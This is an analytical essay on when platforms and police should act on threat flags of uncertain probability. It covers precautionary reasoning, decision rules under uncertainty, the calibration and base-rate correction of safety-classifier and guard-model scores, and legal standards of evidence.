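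The sociologist Lee Clarke offers a more general defence in *Worst Cases* (2005), arguing for more worst-case thinking, which emphasises consequences over probabilities, to balance probabilistic thinking rather than replace it. Clarke's example in the University of Chicago Press's *An Interview with Lee Clarke* is air travel. Passengers know that crashes are extremely rare, but they also know what happens if a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and it is reasonable to worry about both.

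The case for acting on a bare possibility is that the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible, so nobody could repair the mistake of doing nothing. The harm's probability also can't be estimated. Clarke argues in *Possibilistic thinking* that large disasters don't provide a meaningful distribution of past events, and adversaries adapt, so their past attacks are a poor guide to the next one. An agency that waits for a good estimate may get it only after the attack. On this argument, it should therefore act as soon as it can see how the harm might happen.

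### Testing the premises

The formula already accounts for the size of the harm. Raising B from 10,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the threshold for an arrest from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1,000. The threshold stays above zero however large the harm is.

Acting can also cause irreversible harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation, inaction and everything in between create risks. An armed police visit to a harmless person's home could end in a death, and a ban could cut someone in distress off from help. If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to require the visit, it is also enough to forbid it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind and neglect how unlikely a frightening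 outcome is. A missed attack will probably be on the news, while the harm from thousands of needless interventions is spread across many people and easy to overlook.

Read argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that the usual criticisms of precaution don't apply to threats that could be indefinitely bad. This is more persuasive for climate change than for most flags, since even a mass shooting has a limited number of victims. Sunstein accepts that a low risk can justify spending money on prevention, and gives counter-terrorism as an example. He objects to ignoring the risks that prevention itself creates.

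People can often put a range on a probability they can't estimate exactly. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, separates pure uncertainty, in which nobody can assign any probability, from bounded uncertainty, in which the probability lies within a known range. Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty exists but is rare in regulation. When the uncertainty is bounded, officials can sometimes decide by checking both ends of the range. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it is worth having even if nobody knows where in that range the benefits will fall.

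A platform can often find such a bound in its own records. Suppose it flags 50,000 users in a year as possible attackers, and only ten users, flagged or not, are known to have attacked anyone or prepared to. As far as anyone knows, at most 1 flag in 5,000 was right. Even if the platform's responses had prevented nine unknown attacks for each known case, the figure would be 1 in 500, far below the 1 in 11 that would support an arrest. These figures are averages, and a user who sends a dated plan and a photograph of a weapon may be far more likely to attack, but a flag alone does not justify an arrest.

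Clarke also compares worst-case thinking to buying life insurance, which people do even though they are unlikely to die today. But insurers have good statistics on when people die, so buying life insurance means acting on a low probability rather than an unknown one. Unlike an insurance buyer, who pays the premium, a system that raises a flag puts the burden on someone else.

Adversaries adapt, and Axelsson noted that detectors built around the signatures of known attacks have difficulty with new ones. This lowers a system's recall, but it doesn't make an imagined warning sign more reliable, because an analyst can't learn from imagining an attack whether attackers show the sign more often than harmless people do. That attackers are unpredictable is a better argument for precautions that don't require anyone to identify them. For disasters, Clarke advises moving resources to homes, workplaces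 and other local places, which helps in many emergencies without accusing anyone.

### Invented probabilities and many small costs

Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) objects that nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, and calls the doctrine a justification for ignoring unwanted analysis. Paulos (2006), in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, quotes Suskind's judgement that the bar for evidence "was set so low that the word itself almost didn't apply". Schneier on Security's *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010) warns that people who fill gaps in their knowledge with imagination can commit "hasty and dangerous acts".

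Inventing a probability doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an analyst imagines a harm of 10 billion units and assigns it a probability of one in a million. The expected loss is 10,000 units, which easily outweighs the 1,000 units of harm from an arrest. If the probability were one in a billion, the expected loss would be only 10 units, and probably no evidence could show which figure is right. A colleague could just as easily imagine an equally large disaster that the arrest might cause, give it the same probability, and reach the opposite conclusion.

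Defenders reply that precaution should apply only to credible threats. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner makes this a condition, and his fellow philosopher David Resnik calls for "reasonable measures" against threats that are "plausible and serious". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Resnik judges plausibility by scientific arguments such as analogy, precedent and explanatory power, and accepts that a plausible threat may be almost impossible. Sunstein finds Gardiner's condition puzzling, because anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. The condition excludes fantasies, but nearly every flagged threat of a shooting by an angry person with a gun would meet it, because such shootings have plenty of precedents.

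Some decision theorists have argued that precise versions of the precautionary principle contradict other principles of rational choice, while *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* suggests that it can be a coherent decision rule. Even a coherent rule could set far too low a threshold for acting.

Mild actions raise a different problem. Organisations tend to take many of them, so a small error in the estimated probability of a threat can add up to a lot of harm. Suppose a company sends a million warnings, each of which does 1 unit of harm to a harmless user and prevents 100 units if the threat is real. If 1 in 100 recipients is a real threat, the warnings do about as much harm as they prevent. If only 1 in 1,000 is, they do about 900,000 units more harm than good, as much as 900 needless arrests at 1,000 units each, though no single recipient would notice the difference. The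 lower a threshold is, the smaller the probabilities the company has to tell apart, and small probabilities are the hardest to measure.

If the estimates are right and the total burden is just the sum of each warning's burden, a million worthwhile warnings are still worthwhile in total. But the total burden can be larger than that sum, because people start to ignore frequent warnings and investigators run out of time. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends heavily to remove even one of the possible catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are 90% likely. For a team with a fixed number of investigators, the downside of checking a weak flag therefore includes leaving a stronger one unchecked.

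### Rules for unknown probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who know what might happen but not how likely it is. Suppose the police receive a flag about a user and can either ignore it or visit the user at home. A visit causes a loss of 1,000 units in every case, and an attack causes a loss of 10,000. The user may be harmless, planning an attack that a visit would stop, or planning one that it would not stop. The table shows the total loss in each case.

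| Action | Harmless user | Attack that a visit would stop | Attack that a visit would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Visit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |

If the police knew the probabilities, they should visit when the chance of a stoppable attack is above 10%.

**Maximin** means choosing the action with the least bad worst case. The worst case is a loss of 10,000 if the police ignore the flag and 11,000 if they visit, so they should ignore it. This is odd for a rule associated with caution, and it depends on the last column. Without that column, the worst loss from a visit is 1,000, so the police should visit every user whose flag leaves an attack possible, however weak the flag.

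In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive in some conditions. Gardiner, following John Rawls, would use it only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and people care little about what they give up by playing safe. Showing a helpline number might meet the last condition, because people give up so little, but visiting thousands of harmless people would not. Economists object that maximin assumes an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein rejects this objection in the 2024 article because it relies on probabilities that nobody has in a case of pure uncertainty.

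**Minimax regret** compares each loss with the smallest loss possible in the same situation. If the police ignore the flag, their greatest regret is 9,000, which occurs when a visit would have stopped the attack. If they visit, their greatest regret is 1,000, so they should visit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar conflict between rules in Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake, where a chemical might save the lake or might only add to the damage. Minimax regret favours adding the chemical, while maximin favours leaving the lake alone, which Hansson considers the truly precautionary choice.

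Neither rule uses any evidence about the user beyond the list of possible situations. In this example, the police would treat a joke and a detailed plan the same way.

They could instead assume that **all situations are equally likely**. The chance of a stoppable attack is then 1 in 3, so they should visit. But if they listed nine harmless explanations separately, such as a joke, a song lyric or a scene from a novel, the chance would fall to 1 in 11 and they should ignore the flag. Sunstein calls the assumption essentially arbitrary, and here the decision depends on how many separate harmless explanations they list.

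A probability range makes better use of partial knowledge. If the chance of a stoppable attack is between 0.1% and 1%, a visit prevents 10 to 100 units of harm on average but causes 1,000, so the police should ignore the flag. If the range is 1% to 30%, it includes the 10% threshold, so the range alone can't determine whether to visit. A cautious officer might use the 30% and visit, but could still say what further evidence would change the decision.

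**Formal possibility theory** uses degrees of possibility, as in Zadeh's breakfast example, instead of probabilities. Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, set out two rules of this kind. Each situation has a possibility π and each outcome a value u, both between 0 and 1. The value of an action is

pessimistic value = the smallest, over all situations, of max(1 − π, u)

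optimistic value = the largest, over all situations, of min(π, u).

Under the pessimistic rule, a bad outcome counts fully only if the situation leading to it is fully possible. If every situation is fully possible, the pessimistic rule becomes maximin and the optimistic rule becomes maximax, which chooses the action with the best possible outcome. *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (2013) describes the optimistic attitude as "very adventurous".

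Suppose a harmless user has possibility 1, a stoppable attack 0.7 and an unstoppable one 0.3. The police value no visit and no attack at 1, a visit with no attack at 0.8, an attack without a visit at 0.1 and an attack despite a visit at 0. The pessimistic calculation gives 1, 0.3 and 0.7 for ignoring the flag in the three situations, and the lowest of these, 0.3, is the value of ignoring it. The same calculation gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 for visiting, so the value of visiting is 0.7 and a pessimist should visit. The optimistic values are 1 for ignoring and 0.8 for visiting, so an optimist should ignore the flag.

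The pessimist's answer also depends on treating possibility and value as if they were on the same scale. If the police had valued a visit with no attack at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the outcomes would have kept the same ranking, but the value of visiting would have fallen to 0.2 and ignoring would have scored higher. Fargier and Perny show the same kind of reversal in their own example. Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, adds that rules of this type are often indecisive. For example, if the two attacks had possibilities of 0.2 and 0.1, both actions would tie at 0.8 under the original values.

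Fargier and Perny study an alternative that avoids the problem of the common scale by using only rankings. The police would ask in which situations each action turns out better, and choose the action favoured by the more plausible set. Ignoring the flag is better if the user is harmless or the attack is unstoppable, and a harmless user is the most plausible situation, so under this rule they should ignore it. But they would reach the same answer if the attack were a million times worse, because the rule considers only which outcome is better, not by how much.

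Sunstein concludes that no simple rule covers the hardest cases. When the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting would be imprudent, he accepts strong protective measures in the 2024 article, writing that "if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it". The article is about policies on things like pandemics and climate change, where the precautions protect almost everyone they burden. Excessive precaution is harder to accept when the burden falls on one wrongly flagged person.

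### Waiting for another signal

Besides acting now or doing nothing, the police or a company can often wait and see what the user does next. According to Carter and Peterson, however, the central intuition behind the precautionary principle is that it is sometimes rational to act rather than wait for more information. Doctors face the same choice, and *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* explains that a patient's probability of disease can become so high that the doctor should stop testing and start treatment.

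In computer security, acting on every intrusion alarm is costly because hackers are such a small share of users, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2008) therefore treats each alarm as the start of a waiting period and calculates the best time to act. Because the optimal policy is difficult to use in many settings, the paper also proposes a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, the simpler policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than common policies, including "m-strike" rules, which trigger a response after a fixed number of alarms.

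Waiting for more evidence can be better than acting now, even when the chance of a real threat is already above the threshold for acting. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a flagged user is a real threat, and an arrest has a B of 10,000 and a C of 1,000, which puts the threshold at 1 in 11. Arresting the user now has an expected net benefit of 0.2 × 10,000 − 0.8 × 1,000 = 1,200 units. Now suppose a second, independent check will flag 80% of real threats and 1% of harmless people. If the police wait and arrest the user only after a second flag, the expected net benefit rises to 0.2 × 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.8 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1,592 units, because waiting spares nearly all the harmless people and still catches most of the real threats.

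This assumes that nobody attacks during the wait. If there is more than about a 1 in 4 chance that a real attacker would strike before the second check, the police should make the arrest now. The police may therefore need to act immediately on a threat to attack tonight but wait on a vague threat, even if both are equally likely to be real. Waiting is also pointless if the second signal only repeats the first.

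## Do the systems' confidence scores mean what they say?

A threshold such as 1 in 11 is useful only to someone who has a probability to compare with it. In practice, that number usually comes from a classifier's score, and a score of 0.9 often doesn't mean a 90% chance of anything. (This kind of confidence is unrelated to the "confidence" of an association rule.)

### Measuring calibration

Let S be the score that a system gives a case, and let Y be 1 if the case is harmful and 0 if it is not. The system is perfectly calibrated if

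P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s that it gives.

If a system's scores are calibrated, 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Calibration describes groups of cases, because a single message is either harmful or not. A score that is calibrated for readers' labels may not be calibrated for actual attacks. Many studies instead use the system's confidence in whichever label it chose, so verdicts with 95% confidence should be right 95% of the time, whether the verdict is "safe" or "unsafe".

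Analysts usually sort cases into bins of similar scores and compare the average score in each bin with the share of cases that proved harmful. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average score. The points lie on the diagonal if the system is calibrated and below it if the scores are too high. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 messages.

| Score | Messages | Harmful | Observed share | Gap |
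|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 35 | 5% | 5 points |
| 0.5 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 30 points |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

ECE = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.105, or 10.5%.

The Brier score, the average of (S − Y)² over all messages, is 0.118 here, where zero would be perfect. Replacing each score with the observed share in its row would lower the Brier score to 0.099. The difference is due to miscalibration, and the remaining 0.099 reflects how poorly the scores separate harmful messages from harmless ones.

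The ECE doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) therefore adds a signed measure, the average score minus the average outcome. In the table, this measure is +10.5 points, because the scores imply 260 harmful messages and only 155 were harmful.

A calibrated system can also be useless. Suppose a system gives every one of these messages a score of 0.155, the base rate. Its ECE is zero, but its scores don't help a moderator choose which message to read first. Its Brier score is 0.131, worse than that of the miscalibrated system in the table.

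Conversely, a system can rank cases well and be badly calibrated. If the three scores were 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 instead of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a moderator who started with the highest scores would read the messages in the same order, but all three scores would be too high. Although a good ranking is enough for ordering a queue, deciding whether a case has passed a threshold based on the consequences of acting or not acting requires an accurate probability.

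### When the base rate changes

Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it is perfectly calibrated on that mixture. It then gives a score of 0.9 to a message on a platform where 1 message in 10,000 is harmful.

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Since the odds in training were even before the classifier read the message, its content must have multiplied them by 9. On the platform the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so they rise to only 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. If b is the base rate in the training data and b′ is the base rate in the new population, the general formula is

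corrected odds = s / (1 − s) × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

corrected probability = corrected odds / (1 + corrected odds).

A message on this platform would need a score of about 0.999 to reach the 1 in 11 chance that justified an arrest in the earlier example, and about 0.9999 to be more likely harmful than not. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier needs this correction when the shares of the classes change.

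The correction doesn't remove errors in the original score. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the logarithm of the odds stays the same size. If 80% of the training messages that scored 0.9 were harmful, the true odds were 4 to 1, and the corrected figure should be 0.04% instead of 0.09%. The correction shrinks the gap from 10 percentage points to 0.05, but the estimate is still more than twice as high as it should be.

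The formula also assumes that the two populations differ only in their proportion of harmful messages, and that harmful and harmless messages each look the same in both. This is doubtful if the harmless training examples were tidy questions and the platform is full of jokes, lyrics and quotations. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) gives a partial test. If the assumption holds, the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one must be the same in both populations.

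Often nobody knows the new base rate. Methods such as the one in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) estimate it from the scores of unlabelled cases, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. Estimating the base rate is much harder when the harm is very rare. If 0.01% of messages are harmful and a classifier flags 1.1% of harmless messages instead of the 1% its developers expect, the extra flags make up about 0.1% of traffic, ten times the harmful share.

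### What tests of guard models found

A guard model is a language model trained to label a chatbot's inputs or replies as safe or unsafe. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to its two label words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". They left out commercial moderation services because their scores can't simply be interpreted as probabilities.

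WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on chatbots' replies, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. WildGuard and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence and were wrong more often than that confidence implies.

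The models' confidence scores were less reliable on jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards. On these prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of verdicts were wrong. If both figures describe the same verdicts, overconfidence can't explain all of the calibration error, and WildGuard must often have been right with only moderate confidence.

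Its ECE also varied with the chatbot that wrote the reply, from 9.2% for Qwen to 37.3% for Koala. Some of this variation is probably noise, because Liu and colleagues sorted only 33 to 69 replies per chatbot into 15 bins.

Two experiments suggest why the scores are unreliable. The original Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% chance of being safe, but gave the single word "unsafe" only 18.2%. When Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on blank replies, the average chance of "safe" was 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. A blank reply can't be harmful, so the scores depended partly on the prompt.

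Liu and colleagues tried three remedies that don't require retraining:

- Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a number T, which analysts choose using labelled examples. If T is 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75.
- Contextual calibration measures which label the model favours when the input is blank, and corrects for it.
- Batch calibration estimates the same bias from a batch of unlabelled cases.

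Contextual calibration helped most guards on prompts, lowering Llama Guard 2's average ECE from 22.9% to 20.0%, but it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. Temperature scaling was better on replies, though it raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%. No method worked in every case, and most improvements were small.

Newer guards are not consistently better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guards, including their own LLaDA-Guard, in *Safety Reconstructed*. The table shows five of them. Ranking is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. A perfect score is 100.

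| Guard | Ranking (higher is better) | Average ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3 | 9.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1 | 12.7% |
| WildGuard | 92.7 | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 8.8% |

Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 systems at ranking cases but was worse calibrated than most. It wrongly flagged about 20% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito".

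Unlike the others, LLaDA-Guard estimates how likely the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then compares the two. To turn the comparison into a probability, Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, noting that the real proportion is often unknown. Its scores therefore need the base-rate correction before anyone reads them as probabilities on a real platform.

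The same is true of the other results. In the 11 benchmarks for which Liu and colleagues give label counts, the harmful share is at least 12.7%, over a thousand times the 1 in 10,000 in the example above. A low ECE on these benchmarks doesn't establish what a score means in ordinary traffic.

Asking a guard model to reason before its verdict can make its scores less useful. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that reasoning improved accuracy but pushed scores towards 0 and 1. In one case, the "unsafe" score for a safe input rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of safe texts, a model they trained as a safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. If 1 in 10,000 texts were unsafe, even the model without reasoning would produce about 250 false positives for every unsafe text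 it caught.

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found a similar pattern in a guard that reasons about text and images, with 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. Raising the threshold can't separate cases that all score 1. Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. So guard models can be well calibrated, at least on a benchmark.

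### Confidence stated in words

A company that uses a general language model as a judge can prompt it for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues compared these scores with the probabilities the model computes when choosing a label. When QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, answered without reasoning, its confidence scores caught an average of 10.0% of unsafe texts at the same 1% limit on false positives, compared with 30.6% for the label probabilities. On five of the nine datasets, the confidence scores caught none. A likely reason is that the model gives only a few distinct scores, so a threshold can't separate the many texts that share a score.

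Other tests cover general questions rather than threats. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than random guessing with confidence set to the chance of being right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard questions, but underconfident on the easiest. Judging a stranger's intentions from a few messages is surely hard, so models may be overconfident there too.

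How the question is asked also affects a model's confidence score. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting an answer as someone else's reduced overconfidence in their tests, so a company could do the same with the judge's first verdict before asking for its confidence.

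A model may already contain the information needed for a better confidence estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, but this information was almost unrelated to the confidence the models stated. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved its calibration.

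### Repairing the scores

**Temperature scaling** needs labelled examples from the population where the system will work. Liu and colleagues got better results when they chose the temperature, T, using 100 examples from the same dataset as the test. But if only 1 in 10,000 messages on a platform is harmful, a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing no harmful ones. Temperature scaling also can't correct for the base rate, because a score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 whatever the value of T.

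**Recalibration on live traffic** avoids this limit by using recent cases to estimate the probability that each score corresponds to. *QUEST* (2021) describes how Facebook has human reviewers check samples of the content that its classifiers pick out. Platt scaling, a common method, uses labels like those reviewers' judgments to stretch and shift the scores, and the shift can correct for a change in the base rate.

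Meta's MCGrad method also looks for groups of cases in which the scores are wrong. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that it beat Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models in live tests. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it lowered the ECE of 86%. They investigated a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in the data, such as training and test cases that clearly came from different populations.

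Users who adapt can create the same mismatch even if the company makes no mistakes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 accounts with scores above 0.9 were real threats last month, and half of those 100 users learn to choose milder words. The top group now has 50 threats among 950 accounts, so the chance of a threat has fallen from 10% to about 5%. The other 50 have moved to lower scores, where last month's figures make them look safer than they are. The company will notice them only if it also labels some low-scoring accounts, and real threats are so rare there that it may have to label many.

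*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a text without changing its meaning can change guards' scores, so a score can shift even when no one is trying to change it.

**Abstaining** means leaving uncertain cases to someone else. When Na's guard referred the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. At that rate, a service with a million messages a day would refer 500,000 of them, so a real system could refer only a small fraction. A low error rate also means little when threats are rare. If an attacker finds wording that the guard classifies as safe with high confidence, the message will never reach the reviewer.

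### What a calibration standard would specify

*Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a medical reporting guideline, recommends that researchers publish calibration plots for models that output probabilities and give confidence intervals for their results. A standard for threat flags would need similar requirements, beginning with a requirement to state the event that the score is supposed to predict.

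It would also name the **population**. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* explains that a model's calibration is more likely to fail the more its new setting differs from the data used to build it, including in the mix of cases, how common the outcome is and how it is defined. "All messages", "messages that users reported" and "accounts that a first classifier flagged" are different populations, so a calibration result for one may not hold for another.

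Within that population, the standard would require results for the region near the threshold. Suppose a system screens a million messages and gives 1,000 of them a score of 0.9, but only five of those are harmful. If it correctly scores the rest near zero, its overall ECE is about 0.09%, which looks excellent. Yet the messages that someone might act on have a 0.5% chance of being harmful, not the 90% their scores imply.

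An average can hide errors in **subgroups** in the same way. Suppose 30% of messages scored 0.3 are harmful, but the figure is 50% in one language and 10% in another, with equal numbers of messages in each. The system is calibrated at that score overall, but the score is too low for the first language and too high for the second. Tax and colleagues use the term multicalibration for calibration that holds within groups as well as overall. A standard could require it for languages, regions and types of account where there are enough real cases to check.

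The interval between checks should depend on how quickly things change. A monthly check might be enough for a stable service, with an extra check whenever the company changes the classifier, the policy or the chatbot, or finds that users have learned to avoid detection.

Finally, each figure needs an **uncertainty range**. If reviewers check 200 flags with similar scores and confirm ten, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.4% to 9%. That sample is too small to show whether an action with a threshold of 4% is justified. *Pregnancy of unknown location*, a medical validation study, cites a rule of thumb that checking a prediction rule requires at least 100 real events, and ideally 200. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about a million randomly sampled messages to find 100. They can find them faster by concentrating on high scores, but they then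 have to weight the results to represent the whole population.

Tax and colleagues use a measure to help separate miscalibration from chance. It takes the largest difference, over any range of scores, between the predicted and actual numbers of harmful cases, and divides it by the variation expected from chance. A perfectly calibrated system would average about 1.6. The system in the first table would get 9.5, which is strong evidence of miscalibration. With only 100 messages in the same proportions, it would get 3.0.

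### Threats too rare to count

A critic could object that this works for spam or insults but not for the most serious threats. The platform in the earlier example flagged 50,000 users in a year and knew of ten who had attacked someone or prepared to. Ten cases are too few to check even one range of scores properly, let alone several subgroups. If the police stop some of the attacks, there are even fewer outcomes to count.

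One reply is that the platform can calibrate its scores against a more common, earlier event, such as a reviewer's confirmation. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) takes this approach to violations of a platform's rules. It uses human labels for a small subset of content to estimate the share of violations at each score and an upper bound on violations across the whole platform.

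For a feared attack, confirmation covers only the first of two steps. If few attackers are among the cases that reviewers reject, then

P(attack | score) ≈ P(confirmed | score) × P(attack | confirmed, score).

Suppose reviewers confirm 20% of the flags at a given score. If 1 in 500 of the confirmed users would attack, the chance that a flagged user would attack is 0.04%. If 1 in 50 would, it is 0.4%. The platform can measure the 20% accurately and still be uncertain about the chance of an attack by a factor of ten. So the reply is convincing for decisions about which cases to review, where confirmation is the outcome that matters, but much less convincing for decisions about whom to arrest.

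The platform can still put an upper limit on the second step, the chance that a confirmed user attacks someone. If it follows 3,000 confirmed users and none of them attacks anyone, that chance is probably below 0.1%, provided that attacks would come to light and nobody prevented them. This may be low enough to rule out a drastic response based on confirmation alone.

Confirmation by reviewers is of little use if they confirm every case in which an attack is conceivable. A more useful intermediate outcome would be a fact that can't be determined from the message alone, such as whether the user had obtained a weapon or visited the target.

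## How much evidence should each action require?

Police officers often have to act before they know whether someone is dangerous, and the law sets how much evidence they need for each action. In the United States, a hunch isn't enough even for a brief stop, which requires reasonable suspicion. The Supreme Court tied that standard to "specific and articulable facts" in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). An arrest requires probable cause, which the Court called a "fair probability" in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). A claimant in an ordinary civil case has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and some serious civil orders require clear and convincing evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

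### Putting numbers on the standards

Courts have mostly refused to turn these standards into percentages. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car carrying three men and arrested all three. The Supreme Court upheld one of the arrests and held that probable cause can't be quantified. If exactly one man had been responsible, the chance for each would have averaged 1 in 3, but the Court thought it reasonable to infer that any or all of them knew about the drugs.

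Some judges have put numbers on legal standards of proof when asked. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein polled the other judges of his court, and those who put a figure on proof beyond reasonable doubt chose between 76% and 95%. In a 1982 survey of federal judges by the law professor C.M.A. McCauliff, the average answers were roughly 45% for probable cause and 30% for reasonable suspicion. The formula that weighs the harm of each error gives a similar threshold for convictions. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, as an old legal maxim suggests, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%.

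The reluctance to count matters more when the evidence comes from a detector. *Florida v. Harris* (2013) concerned a drug-sniffing dog. Florida's supreme court had required records of how often the dog's alerts in the field were false. The US Supreme Court rejected that requirement and preferred results from controlled tests. It pointed out that nobody notices the drugs a dog misses on patrol, and that an apparently false alert may be a response to a lingering smell. Field records do have these defects, but controlled tests don't measure how often a dog's alerts on the street are correct.

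Two older cases concern combinations of weak signals, like the e-Borders rules. In *Reid v. Georgia* (1980), the Court found that an early flight from Fort Lauderdale, a lack of checked luggage and an apparent attempt to hide a travelling companion were not enough for a stop, since they fitted "a very large category of presumably innocent travelers". In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), a man had paid $2,100 in cash for tickets from Honolulu to Miami, stayed only 48 hours, looked nervous and used a name that didn't match his phone number. The Court accepted that each fact was consistent with innocent travel but found that together they gave reasonable suspicion. The cases differ in how many harmless travellers share the pattern, though the Court did not have a count in either case.

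Canada's Supreme Court held in *R. v. Chehil* (2013) that reasonable suspicion concerns a reasonable *possibility* of crime, while reasonable grounds to believe concern a *probability*. Reasonable suspicion still requires far more than being able to imagine a crime. It must rest on objective facts tied to the person, and those facts must not also fit large numbers of innocent people.

### Matching the evidence to the response

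Probable cause for an arrest usually concerns a crime that someone has already committed or is committing, whereas many flags concern one that may never happen. California's gun violence restraining orders, which temporarily take away a person's guns, are a closer model. A judge can grant a police officer's request for an emergency order, which lasts up to 21 days, on reasonable cause to believe that the person is an immediate danger. An order lasting one to five years requires clear and convincing evidence, and BWJP's *ERPO State Statutes* (2024) explains that it is issued after notice and a hearing.

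A similar scale for flags could look like this. The law sets the standard for an arrest, but companies have much more freedom to set the standards for the other responses.

| Response | Evidence it should require | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Extra review | A hunch or a weak score | It does little harm if the user faces no penalty meanwhile |
| Blocking one answer | Reasonable suspicion about the request | The user can rephrase, and nobody has to judge their character |
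| Temporary suspension | Reasonable suspicion based on the account's own conduct | The company can undo it within days |
| Permanent ban | More likely than not that the user broke a stated rule | The user may lose work, contacts or a livelihood |
| Referral to the police | Specific facts, beyond alarming words, that point to serious harm | The company can't control or undo what the police do |
| Arrest | Probable cause to believe that the person committed a crime | The person loses their liberty |

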